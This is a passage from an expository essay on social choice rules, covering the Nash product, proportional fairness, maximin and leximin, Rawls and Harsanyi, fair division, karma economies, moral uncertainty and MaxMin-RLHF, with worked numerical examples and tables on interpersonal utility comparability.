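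Strengthening one condition in Moulin's derivation of the power means produces the logarithm. His first step gives a sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where u now measures gains over a fixed zero. Suppose raising Ann's gain from 1 to 2 makes up for some loss to Bob. If multiplying Ann's gains alone by ten must leave the ranking unchanged, a rise from 10 to 20 must make up for the same loss. So g must rise equally for equal ratios, and only the logarithm does that. Moulin's common-scale condition leaves p open, but this stronger condition fixes it at 0. Anyone who thinks we can compare Ann's units with Bob's has no reason to accept the stronger condition.

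Pagano and Schlenga (2026), in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, apply the rule to people forming groups, such as teams. Each person assigns a number to every other person, and their utility is the sum of the numbers they assigned to the others in their group. Being alone is worth 0 whatever numbers people report, so it is a natural baseline for measuring gains. Because the rule is scale invariant, nobody can gain priority by "naming the bigger number".

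In one example, pairing four people one way gives utilities of 4, 0, 4 and 0, and pairing them another way gives everyone 1. The sum is higher for the first pairing, and the product is higher for the second. The example also shows why the rule must exclude options that leave anyone below the reference point. Putting all four in one group gives them −5, −9, −5 and −9, but the product is 2,025 because the minus signs cancel.

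### Proportional fairness

The Nash rule has an equivalent definition in terms of percentages. Let party i gain aᵢ under the Nash choice and bᵢ under some other option, and suppose the system may randomise. It could then move a small distance t from the first towards the second, giving party i a gain of aᵢ + t(bᵢ − aᵢ). The Nash choice maximises the sum of logarithms, so this move cannot increase it. The rate of change at t = 0 must therefore be zero or negative:

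(b₁ − a₁)/a₁ + (b₂ − a₂)/a₂ + … + (bₙ − aₙ)/aₙ ≤ 0

Each term is one party's percentage change, so no alternative to the Nash choice makes these changes sum to more than zero. Network engineers call this condition proportional fairness. Conversely, if a choice meets this condition, the ratios bᵢ/aᵢ average at most 1 for any alternative, so their product is also at most 1 and no alternative has a larger product of gains.

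The condition also guarantees each party at least 1/n of the largest gain it could get under any option that leaves nobody below the reference point. This follows because the n ratios average at most 1 and none is negative, so no single ratio can exceed n.

Suppose 70 people want a system to give answer X and 30 want answer Y. Each person's utility is 1 when they get their preferred answer and 0 otherwise. If the system gives X a fraction q of the time, total utility is 70q + 30(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1, so the utilitarian rule always gives X. Under maximin, q = 0.5. The Nash rule maximises 70 log q + 30 log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives 70/q = 30/(1 − q), so q = 0.7.

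We can check this using percentages. Raising q from 0.7 to 0.8 gives each of the 70 people a 14.3% gain and each of the 30 people a 33.3% loss, and the two totals cancel. Moving from an even split to 0.7 gives each of the 70 a 40% gain and each of the 30 a 40% loss. The total gain exceeds the total loss, so the even split fails the test.

A compromise answer, Z, is also available and is worth 0.6 to everyone. The brackets show the utilities of an X supporter and a Y supporter.

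| Rule | X and Y only | With Z |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | always X (1, 0) | always X (1, 0) |
| Nash | X 70%, Y 30% (0.7, 0.3) | X 25%, Z 75% (0.7, 0.45) |
| Egalitarian | X 50%, Y 50% (0.5, 0.5) | always Z (0.6, 0.6) |

Under the Nash rule, the compromise raises the minority's utility by half at no cost to the majority.

These results treat each person as a party. If the two camps counted as one party each, the Nash rule would split the answers evenly between X and Y. Weighting the camps by size, by raising each camp's gain to the power of its share, restores the 70/30 split. The Nash split also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. If Y supporters cared ten times as much, the utilitarian rule would always give Y, but the Nash rule would still give X 70% of the time. This is an advantage if people exaggerate how much they care, but it is a serious fault if the minority really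 would suffer ten times as much.

### Goods that cannot be divided

Maximising the product also makes an allocation of divisible goods envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. The result is the same as in a market where everyone starts with an equal budget, so each person could have bought anyone else's bundle. Envy can remain when items can't be divided. If two heirs both want a single painting, one of them will envy the other.

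A weaker standard is envy-freeness up to one good, which allows Ann to envy Bob only if removing some single item from Bob's bundle would end her envy. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that maximising the product always meets this standard when a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. The allocation is also Pareto efficient, meaning no other allocation is better for someone and worse for nobody.

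Suppose, for contradiction, that Ann values her own bundle at a and Bob's at b, and would still envy Bob no matter which one item was removed from his bundle. Bob values his own bundle at c. Among Bob's items that Ann wants, choose the one with the lowest ratio of Bob's value to Ann's, and let x be its value to Ann and y its value to Bob.

1. Because this item has the lowest ratio of Bob's value to Ann's, y/x is at most c/b, the ratio for the whole bundle.
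2. Because Ann would still envy Bob without the item, a + x is less than b.
3. Multiplying the two gives (y/x)(a + x) < c, which rearranges to (a + x)(c − y) > ac.

The left side of the last inequality is the product after Bob's item moves to Ann, and the right side is the product before. So the original allocation did not have the largest product after all.

Letting people take turns to pick an item also meets the standard, but it can miss swaps that both people would welcome. The utilitarian and maximin rules can each fail the standard. Suppose Ann values each of four identical items at 3 and Bob values each at 1. The utilitarian rule gives Ann all four. Maximin gives Ann one and Bob three, which makes their utilities equal, but Ann would still envy Bob if one of his items were removed. The Nash rule gives them two each. Scaling people's values to equal totals would fix this example, but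 the utilitarian rule can still fail. Suppose Ann assigns 100 points to each of ten items and none to an eleventh, while Bob assigns 90 to each of the ten and 100 to the eleventh. The utilitarian rule gives Ann ten items and Bob one.

Spliddit, a fair-division website, adopted the Nash rule in May 2016. A user dividing an inheritance between four brothers had complained about the previous algorithm, which divided five equally valued items among three people as 3, 1 and 1. The Nash rule divides them as 2, 2 and 1, since 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. Caragiannis and colleagues also compared what each person gets under the Nash rule with what they could secure by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are people and choosing last. With three people, the rule guarantees each person only half of that amount. But in 1,281 real divisions on the site, it gave everyone the full amount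 more than 95% of the time, and nobody got less than three-quarters of it.

The theorem does not extend to all preferences. When items are worth more together than apart, like the two shoes in a pair, sometimes no allocation is both efficient and envy-free up to one good. The theorem also does not apply to a language model that gives everyone the same answers, because nobody has a separate bundle to envy.

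### Karma and repeated decisions

A recent argument for the Nash rule comes from research on controlling roads and power grids. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) consider who should get to use a motorway's priority lane each day. Asking drivers how urgent their trips are gives them all a reason to claim the maximum. Charging money favours the rich, and the public often resists it. New York's congestion charge began in 2025 at a peak price of $9 instead of the planned $15. The economist William Vickrey had first proposed congestion pricing for the city's subway more than seventy years earlier.

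Elokda and colleagues propose that drivers bid with karma, a currency they cannot buy or sell. The winners pay, and the system shares the payments among all drivers at the end of each day. A driver who gives way today can bid more on a day when the trip matters. The researchers argue that the right measure of success is the product of drivers' long-run average utilities, because it captures both fairness and efficiency when one driver's urgency cannot be compared with another's.

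In a simple example, Ann and Bob compete for one place in the lane each day, and each has an urgent trip on half of the days, independently of the other. Ann's ordinary trips are worth 1 and her urgent ones 4, while Bob reports 10 and 40. The utilitarian rule gives Bob the place every day. A daily coin toss gives Ann an average of 1.25 and Bob 12.5. To maximise the long-run product, the system gives the place to whoever has an urgent trip and tosses a coin when neither or both do. Ann then averages 1.625 and Bob 16.25, so both do 30% better than with the coin. This is efficient because the system compares each driver's trips with that driver's other trips. It is also fair, since the system doesn't compare Ann's scale with Bob's and his higher numbers give him no advantage.

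Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, drivers who bid in their own interest produce the allocation that maximises this product. A designer can therefore reach the Nash outcome without using money or knowing how urgent anyone's trips are. But that outcome may not be fair. If Bob's trips really are ten times as important because he drives patients to hospital, an equal supply of karma gives them too little weight.

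### Where the sum and the minimum agree

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends products in a series of online essays on what he calls geometric rationality. In one of them, *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), he points out that sums and maximin both depend on how we scale people's utilities, and that each has its own kind of "utility monster". A sum gives nearly everything to someone who reports vast utility from every cookie. Maximin gives nearly everything to someone who hates the world and can gain only a billionth of a unit. The product avoids both problems because rescaling one person's gains doesn't change which option has the largest product.

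Garrabrant also proves that, for the right choice of scales, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules both accept the Nash choice. If we divide each party's gains by what that party gets under the Nash choice, everyone gets 1 under that choice. By the proportional fairness condition, the average under any other option is at most 1, so no option has a larger sum. No option can give everyone more than 1 either, because the average would then exceed 1.

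The result is elegant, but it supports the Nash rule less than it seems to, because the scales come from the Nash choice and a new decision generally needs new ones. Utilitarians who think they already know how one person's welfare compares with another's would not agree to rescale it each time. In reply to a comment on the essay, Garrabrant accepts that the argument concerns preferences and not welfare. He also suggests that the Nash rule might be worth using for fairness even if we could compare utilities.

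### Choosing the reference point

The Nash rule avoids comparing units between parties only by measuring each party's gains from a reference point, and the choice of reference point can decide the result. In the three-option example from the start, we can keep the first two parties' reference points at 0 and make the rule select any of the options by changing only the third party's.

| Third party's reference point | Product for A (10, 10, 1) | Product for B (9, 5, 3) | Product for C (4, 4, 4) | Choice |
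|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | **200** | 180 | 80 | A |
| 0 | 100 | **135** | 64 | B |
| 2.5 | ruled out | 22.5 | **24** | C |

The worse the third party's reference point, the less that party gets.

If the reference point is very bad for everyone, the product of gains behaves like a weighted sum, because percentage changes are nearly proportional to absolute ones when everyone is far above that point. At −10 for all three parties, the products are 4,400, 3,705 and 2,744, so the Nash rule agrees with the utilitarian rule on A. This is a problem for Kaneko and Nakamura's version, because if the origin is something like everyone's death, most everyday decisions happen so far above it that the rule gives little extra protection to whoever is worst off.

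Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same difficulty in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They imagine a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treat the theories as bargainers, weighted by the person's confidence in each. There is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The reference point could be each theory's worst available option, a lottery that picks one theory to decide, or doing nothing.

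Setting each theory's zero at its worst available option can produce odd results. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is equally confident in two moral theories, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The scores under the two theories are (10, 10) for cash transfers to the poor, (20, 0) for vegan leaflets and (15, 9) for fighting a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. Fighting the disease has the largest product. Then the grant-maker receives a fourth application, for painful and nearly pointless experiments on rats, which scores (−50, 0). Nobody would fund it, but it lowers the first theory's zero from 10 to −50, and cash transfers now win by 600 to 585. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst score among efficient options only, which prevents this.

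Defenders of the Nash rule can reply that many problems come with a natural zero. An heir who receives no furniture gets nothing from the estate, and a solar household that has to shut off completely exports nothing. Garrabrant suggests a default world in which everyone can have a utility of at least zero at once, but leaves open how to find it. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* assumes that each party's fallback is worth zero. The reply works well for furniture and electricity, but less well for a language model that gives everyone the same answers. There the zero might be a refusal to answer, the previous model's replies or each group's least favourite reply, and each choice would benefit different groups.

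### Threats and power

Nash's original reference point, what happens without a deal, also raises a moral problem. Suppose two parties divide 100 units of money, and each party's utility is the money it receives. If their fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, the Nash rule gives the first party (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2. A platform that would have 40 without an agreement gets 70 when it divides the money with couriers who would have nothing. Threats make the problem worse, because if both fallbacks are 0 and one party can credibly threaten an action that would cost itself 5 and the other 25, its share rises from 50 to 60 even though it never carries out the threat.

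Nash's theory was partly meant to capture this. He interpreted the symmetry condition as equal bargaining skill, and *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In the version he published in 1953, the players' threats determine the disagreement point. Using threats this way is reasonable for predicting what hard bargainers will agree to, but it is a poor standard of fairness because it rewards people for their ability to do harm.

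The best reply is to keep multiplying gains but measure them from a zero point that doesn't depend on anyone's power to threaten the others. Kaneko and Nakamura's origin meets this condition, as does an heir inheriting nothing. The designer must then defend the zero point on moral grounds and can't appeal to what the parties would have agreed to. Using the status quo doesn't avoid this problem, because it protects people's existing advantages.

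### Parties with nothing to gain

When every option leaves at least one party with no gain, all the products are zero. Caragiannis and colleagues then find the largest group who can all gain at once and maximise the product within that group. Anyone outside it gets nothing. This keeps both of their guarantees but can be harsh. If two heirs want the same single painting, one gets it and the other gets nothing. Adding a small constant to everyone's gains also makes the products positive, but this amounts to lowering the reference point, and the choice then depends on the size of the constant.

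A party who gains only under an option that is bad for everyone else is a harder case. Suppose one option gives 999 people 10 each and Ann nothing, and another gives all 1,000 people 0.01. A system that has to pick one outright will choose the second, because the product of gains under the first is zero, so Ann has a veto over the first option. She loses that veto if the system can alternate or randomise. It will then use the second option about one time in a thousand, and the others will keep 99.9% of their gains.

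### Objections from moral uncertainty

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash rule with adding up the theories' scores, weighted by confidence. A donor torn between poverty relief and animal welfare might want to divide the money between them. If the benefits are proportional to the money, a weighted sum never ranks dividing it above giving it all to one cause, whereas the Nash rule can recommend dividing it in proportion to the donor's confidence. But the Nash rule ranks this division equally with tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner, since each theory's expected score is the same. People who like to divide their donations don't usually consider the two equally good. A defender could apply the product once the outcome of chance is known, which favours dividing the money, but would then have to accept choices like H over G in the previous section, where everyone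 prefers the rejected option.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend their own bargaining approach. They show that splitting money between moral theories in proportion to the donor's confidence in each is not enough. Suppose a donor is equally confident in a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she funded fertility and contraception equally, the effects would cancel out, even though malaria nets are better than achieving nothing according to both theories. A bargain between the theories would put all the money into nets.

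Kaczmarek and colleagues add that bargaining avoids comparing scores across theories and keeps a theory the donor barely believes from dominating the decision by assigning it enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt agree that the Nash rule is better than a weighted sum at preventing this, but they show that it can still happen with some reference points. In their 2019 paper, they tentatively preferred a weighted sum with rescaled scores. The version published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

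Their most practical objection to the Nash rule is that its recommendations can depend on whether an agent takes decisions separately or together. In their example, an agent must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. One theory gives most weight to the donation and the other to the killing, and they recommend opposite choices on both. If the agent takes the decisions separately, the Nash rule recommends tossing a fair coin for each, which gives both theories an expected score of 0. If the agent takes them together, the rule follows each theory on the issue to which that theory gives most weight, and both score 9 out of a possible 10. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way, provided the issues are independent.

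An AI system that applied the Nash rule prompt by prompt would miss the same kind of compromise. The designer can avoid this by applying the rule to the whole policy, or by carrying unused influence forward as karma does, but still has to choose which decisions the policy covers. Elokda and colleagues welcome the freedom to put electricity and transport in one karma economy or in two. A choice like this looks arbitrary to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, because it would make a household's share of electricity depend on whether its driving draws on the same budget.

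## The case for putting the worst-off first

The utilitarian and Nash rules can both justify making the worst-off person even worse off if other people gain enough. The egalitarian rule never allows this. Rawls gave its best-known defence, although he defended a narrower principle than the rule that engineers now use.

### Rawls's argument

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls imagines people agreeing on the principles that will govern their society. They choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents, religion or aims in life. Unlike Harsanyi's impartial observer, they have no probabilities to work with, because they don't know what kind of society they live in.

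Rawls grants that looking only at the worst outcome is usually a poor way to choose under uncertainty. He thinks it makes sense under three conditions:

- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that choosing from behind the veil of ignorance meets all three conditions to a high degree. Someone who agreed to maximise average utility might turn out to belong to a religious minority whose freedom the majority had restricted for its own benefit. The parties would therefore secure equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity. Any remaining inequalities would have to benefit the least advantaged, a requirement he calls the difference principle.

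The difference principle does not require equality. Suppose a society can choose between four pay scales, which give the better-paid and the worse-paid group these incomes:

| Pay scale | Incomes | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | (10, 10) | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Small gap | (20, 13) | 33 | 260 | **13** |
| Medium gap | (26, 12) | 38 | **312** | 12 |
| Large gap | (30, 9) | **39** | 270 | 9 |

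Paying some people more can cover the cost of training and encourage production, so both groups do better with a small pay gap than with equal pay. The difference principle forbids widening the gap further, because that helps the better-paid at the others' expense.

The numbers in this table are incomes because Rawls measured people's positions by "primary goods", not utilities. These goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, are useful whatever someone's aims in life. He applied the principle only to a society's basic institutions and the life prospects they create. A system that maximises the lowest utility in each decision differs from Rawls's principle in both respects.

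### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that maximin requires extreme aversion to risk. Someone who followed it would have to take a dull, badly paid job at home in New York over an excellent one in Chicago, however safe the flight, because the plane might crash.

Rawls discusses an example that shows how extreme maximin can be. One option pays 0 in the first of two possible circumstances and n in the second. The other pays 1/n in the first and 1 in the second. When n is 100, maximin chooses the second option because its worst payment, 0.01, is higher than the first option's, 0. Someone maximising the expected payment would choose it only if the first circumstance were at least about 99.99% likely.

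Harsanyi argues that refusing to use probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. Someone who chooses to receive $100 if a candidate wins, rather than $100 if she loses, acts as though the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Similarly, someone who follows maximin behind the veil acts as though they were almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, and nothing justifies that belief.

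In another of Harsanyi's examples, a moral one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the patient with cancer. That is doubtful if utility measures the life each patient has left. Whoever goes without the drug dies, so the minimum is the same either way, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the patient who would recover. Harsanyi's other main moral example is stronger. A very expensive treatment could slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deny many others a higher education. Maximin requires the treatment no matter how many people lose out.

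In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) answered that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. He also answered that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", so it did not tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi replied that his own examples work just as well for a national health budget, and asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply.

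Rawls later conceded that reasoning from the worst case strongly supports the basic liberties but gives the difference principle little support. He based that principle mainly on reciprocity, the idea that people who cooperate as equals should not gain at the expense of those who have less. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) accordingly traces the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than a technical mistake about probability.

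Harsanyi seems right that the number of people affected can't determine which principle applies. Rawls has a better reason for restricting his principle to basic institutions, which is that they shape people's whole lives and are hard to leave. But this reason gives little support to maximising the lowest utility in a recommendation system that people can stop using.

The second and third conditions can also lead a utilitarian to similar conclusions. If a person's utility rises steeply up to a decent minimum and hardly at all above it, maximising average utility will usually protect that minimum too. Rawls accepted that such a utility function could be constructed, but thought it would merely restate his moral assumptions. Designers who already use utility functions of this shape should be wary of applying maximin as well, because that would count the same concern twice.

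### Hammond's equity axiom

The economist Peter Hammond argued for the egalitarian rule directly in terms of utilities, without a veil of ignorance. Suppose two options differ only for Ann and Bob. Ann is worse off than Bob under both, but she does better under the first option and he does better under the second. Under Hammond's equity axiom, the first option is at least as good as the second.

*On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) compares Hammond's axiom with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which applies only when Ann gains exactly as much as Bob loses. Hammond's axiom puts no limit on Bob's loss. It ranks (2, 3) at least as high as (1, 100), even though Bob loses 97 and Ann gains only 1.

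In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) use Hammond's argument to show where this leads. If a ranking satisfies the equity axiom, strict Pareto, anonymity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be leximin. Independence and Pareto together imply that only the lists of utilities matter. The earlier options B, with utilities (9, 5, 3), and C, with (4, 4, 4), show how the rest of the argument works:

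1. Starting from B, lower the first party from 9 to 3.8 and raise the third from 3 to 3.3. The third party is still the worse off of the two, so by the equity axiom (3.8, 5, 3.3) is at least as good as B.
2. Lower the second party from 5 to 3.8 and raise the third from 3.3 to 3.6. By the same axiom, (3.8, 3.8, 3.6) is at least as good as the previous list.
3. Everyone is better off in C than in this last list, so C is better than B.

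A similar chain exists whenever one option has a higher minimum than another. With more people, the chain has more steps. Each step lowers one person's utility to just below the target minimum and slightly raises the worst-off person's. If the lowest utilities tie, the same steps work among the remaining people. Anonymity lets us line up the two lists from lowest to highest, even if different people are worst off in each.

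In *Equity in Two Person Situations*, Hammond (1979) proved that a standard of equity for conflicts between two people extends to every choice, provided utilities can take any values and independence holds. Someone who accepts his equity axiom for two people therefore can't reject leximin for a million users without giving up one of the other conditions.

But the axiom assumes most of the conclusion, since it is close to maximin for two people. In step 1, applying it takes 5.2 from one party to give another 0.3. D'Aspremont and Gevers call it extremist, and describe leximin as making the lowest rank with something at stake a dictator. The axiom is more plausible when a system can tell who is worse off but not by how much, because then nobody can say that Bob's loss is larger than Ann's gain.

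### When there is more to share

The egalitarian rule has another advantage when people share a single resource that can be divided into any amounts, such as computing time. If the total grows, the system can raise the lowest utility by giving everyone a little more, so nobody loses. Economists call this property resource monotonicity.

Under the utilitarian rule, a person can end up worse off when there is more to share, if someone's marginal utility increases with the amount they receive. Suppose Ann gets a utility of a² from a hours of computing time, because her simulations become useful only when they run for long enough, while Bob gets 4b from b hours. With 3 hours available, the sum is largest when Bob gets all of them, since 12 is more than 9. With 8 hours, it is largest when Ann gets all of them, since 64 is more than 32. Bob loses everything when the total grows, so he has a reason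 to oppose buying more computers. The egalitarian rule gives Ann 2 hours and Bob 1 in the first case, and 4 hours each in the second, so each person's utility rises from 4 to 16.

The Nash rule lets both gain in this example, but it doesn't always do so when there are several resources. Suppose each of Ann's tasks needs one unit of memory and two of processing, and each of Bob's needs two of memory and one of processing. With 30 units of each resource, all three rules give Ann and Bob 10 tasks each. If the server gains another 30 units of processing, the utilitarian rule gives Ann 30 tasks and Bob none. The Nash rule gives Ann 15 and Bob 7.5, so Bob still completes fewer than before. The egalitarian rule leaves both at 10.

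When items can't be divided, even the egalitarian rule can leave someone worse off after an item is added. Suppose Ann enjoys hitting a tennis ball against a wall, but Bob and Carl enjoy tennis only with a partner. If they have one racket, Ann can use it all the time, because it is worth nothing to the others. If they have two, under the rule each pair plays a third of the time, so Ann plays only two-thirds of the time.

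### Training a model for its worst-served group

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A single reward model can fail groups with unusual preferences, so Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the egalitarian rule to RLHF in *MaxMin-RLHF*.

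A single reward model learns an average of its annotators' preferences. Suppose 80% of annotators choose answer X over answer Y nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose Y over X nine times out of ten. X wins 74% of the time in the pooled data, so the model scores X higher for everyone, including the minority who prefer Y.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove what they call an impossibility theorem about how much reward a group loses when it shares a model with other groups instead of having one trained for it alone. Both rewards are measured after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the group makes up a share η of the population, the loss is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where ε measures how far the group's preferences differ from those of the other groups. The minimum loss is therefore larger for smaller groups and for those with more unusual preferences.

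"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because no single model can be ideal for groups that want different things, including one trained by maximin. The theorem is a good argument against pooling everyone's comparisons, but not for choosing the minimum over the sum or the product. Once each group has its own reward model, a developer can combine the rewards by any of the three rules.

The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance which group an annotator belongs to:

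1. Choose the number of groups and give each one a reward model.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons made by its own annotators. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process settles.
4. Train the language model in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the model to raise it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

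The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on the pooled comparisons wrote positive but long-winded reviews, while the maximin model wrote short, positive ones. This was an easy test, because a short positive review satisfies both groups.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and also judged the results. In each pair, the method sorted all the annotators into the right groups by the fourth iteration. The table shows the percentage of the time each trained model's answers beat the original model's. The first number in each cell is for the majority group in the unbalanced data.

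| Pair of groups | One reward model, 10:1 data | One reward model, 1:1 data | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Second | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Third | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Compared with a single reward model trained on 10:1 data, maximin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. The majority also did slightly better, and the average across the two groups rose from about 50% to 57%. But maximin's two separate reward models learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the single model trained on 1:1 data. Against that model, the group that was the minority in the 10:1 data gains about 4 points on average, or about two answers on only 50 test prompts, and the other group gains about 1 point.

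These results support learning separate reward models more than they support maximin. Both groups did better under maximin, so the experiment did not involve trading one group's gain against the other's loss. A direct test would keep the separate reward models fixed and compare maximizing the minimum reward with maximizing the sum and the product. It would also need a defensible common zero for the groups' rewards, because maximin depends on reward levels and comparisons between answers show only differences.

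### What maximin can demand

Rawls acknowledged that, under the difference principle, whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the prospects of the worst-off rise or fall by a penny. He answered that such choices don't arise in a society with equal liberties and fair opportunities, because competition and widespread education keep large gaps from lasting. He later added that taxes could transfer part of any large gain to the worst-off.

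These answers depend on facts about economies that may not hold for an AI system. Developers who compare thousands of versions of a model may well find one that raises the lowest score slightly and lowers all the others substantially. Chatbot users also have no tax system through which those who gain can compensate those who lose.

A person who is very hard to help creates a similar problem. Suppose an automated tutor has 100 hours to divide among ten students. Nine of them score 5 and would gain 1 point per hour. The tenth scores 2 and would gain 0.01 points per hour. Maximin gives the tenth student all 100 hours, which raises that student's score to 3, although the other nine could have gained a total of 100 points. The nine get no tutoring because the tenth can improve slightly. If the tenth could not improve at all, maximin would be indifferent to how the hours were divided, and leximin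 would give them to the other nine.

Maximin also ignores group size. In the earlier example, 70 people wanted answer X and 30 wanted answer Y, and maximin gave each answer half the time. It would do the same if 999 people wanted X and one wanted Y. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a handful of annotators could steer the training by supplying extreme comparisons and forming their own group.

Egalitarians can reply that the number of people on each side should not settle the matter when a few stand to lose something vital, because small conveniences for many people don't justify ruining someone's life. This is a good reply when the decision concerns medical care or personal safety, but a much weaker one when the groups disagree about how long a film review should be.

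### Leximin, thresholds and basic goods

Leximin fixes only one of maximin's faults, its indifference to gains that leave the minimum unchanged, and still gives the tenth student all the hours.

A sufficiency threshold gives priority only to people who have less than enough. One version maximises the sum among the options that bring everyone up to the threshold. In the three-option example, a threshold of 1 selects A, a threshold of 3 selects B and a threshold of 4 selects C, so the designer has to justify the threshold chosen. This version gives no answer when no option brings everyone up to the threshold.

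Another version minimises the total amount by which people fall short of a threshold. If the threshold is a score of 10, the tutor gives nine students the 5 hours each needs to reach it, and the tenth student gets the remaining 55. If the threshold is 4, only the tenth student falls short and again gets all 100 hours. A threshold therefore protects the other students only if it is above their starting scores.

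The most defensible reply, and the closest to what Rawls proposed, is to apply maximin to a short list of basic goods and use another rule for everything else. For a language model, the list might include safe medical advice and the ability to use the service in one's own language, but not a preferred tone. A designer could first maximise the worst-served group's results on these goods, then maximise average satisfaction with the rest. A group may still be hard to help with one of the basic goods, so the designer might also need to limit how much others give up for a very small improvement.

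Even Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation in studies of income tax, because it requires less detailed comparison of people's utilities than the utilitarian sum does. If such a study recommended a top tax rate of 50%, he would expect the utilitarian rate to be a little lower.

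## What each rule assumes about comparing people's utilities

A designer who adds utilities has to know whether Ann gains more than Bob loses. Maximin requires knowing only which of them is worse off. The Nash rule requires neither comparison, but it does require a reference point. The economists Sen, d'Aspremont, Gevers and Kevin Roberts proved theorems between 1970 and 1980 about which rules each kind of information allows.

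### Rescalings that carry no information

Their method is like checking whether a statement about temperature holds in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The second temperature is twice the first only in Celsius, so the claim that it is "twice as warm" depends on the scale. But a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 20 to 25 on either scale.

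One first lists the rescalings of utilities that would change the numbers without changing any fact about the people, then rejects every rule whose ranking of options can change under one of them. A longer list means the utilities carry less information, so fewer rules remain.

Shilov and colleagues set out four levels of information for engineers. They write in terms of costs, which the table converts to utilities.

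| Level | Rescalings that carry no information | What we can compare between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal level comparability | uᵢ → φ(uᵢ), with the same increasing function φ for everyone | who is worse off |
| Cardinal non-comparability | uᵢ → aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with a separate aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ for each person | nothing |
| Cardinal unit comparability | uᵢ → auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a > 0 for everyone | who gains or loses more |
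| Cardinal full comparability | uᵢ → auᵢ + b, with the same a > 0 and b for everyone | both |

An ordinal scale records only the order of outcomes. A cardinal scale also records the relative sizes of a person's gains. The utilities that Harsanyi and Nash derived from choices between lotteries are only cardinal, the second level, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. Reaching the third or fourth level requires a further fact or judgement about how one person's scale corresponds to another's.

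The three options from the first section, A (10, 10, 1), B (9, 5, 3) and C (4, 4, 4), show how the rules respond to rescaling. The reference point for the product stays at zero.

| Change to the utilities | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Multiply everyone's by 10 | A | B | C |
| Multiply the third party's by 10 | C | B | A |
| Add 10 to the third party's | A | A | A |
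| Add 10 to everyone's | A | A | C |
| Take everyone's logarithm | B | B | C |

The sum is unaffected when we add a constant to anyone's utilities, but not when we change one person's unit. The minimum is unaffected by any increasing change that applies to everyone alike, but not by a change to one person. The product is unaffected by changes of unit. It switches to A in the two rows that add 10 only because the reference point stays at zero. If the reference point moves up by 10 as well, the gains are the same as before and the choice is B again. (That the product still selects B after taking logarithms is a coincidence. The product ranks (100, 2) above (10, 10), but the product of the logarithms ranks them the other way round.)

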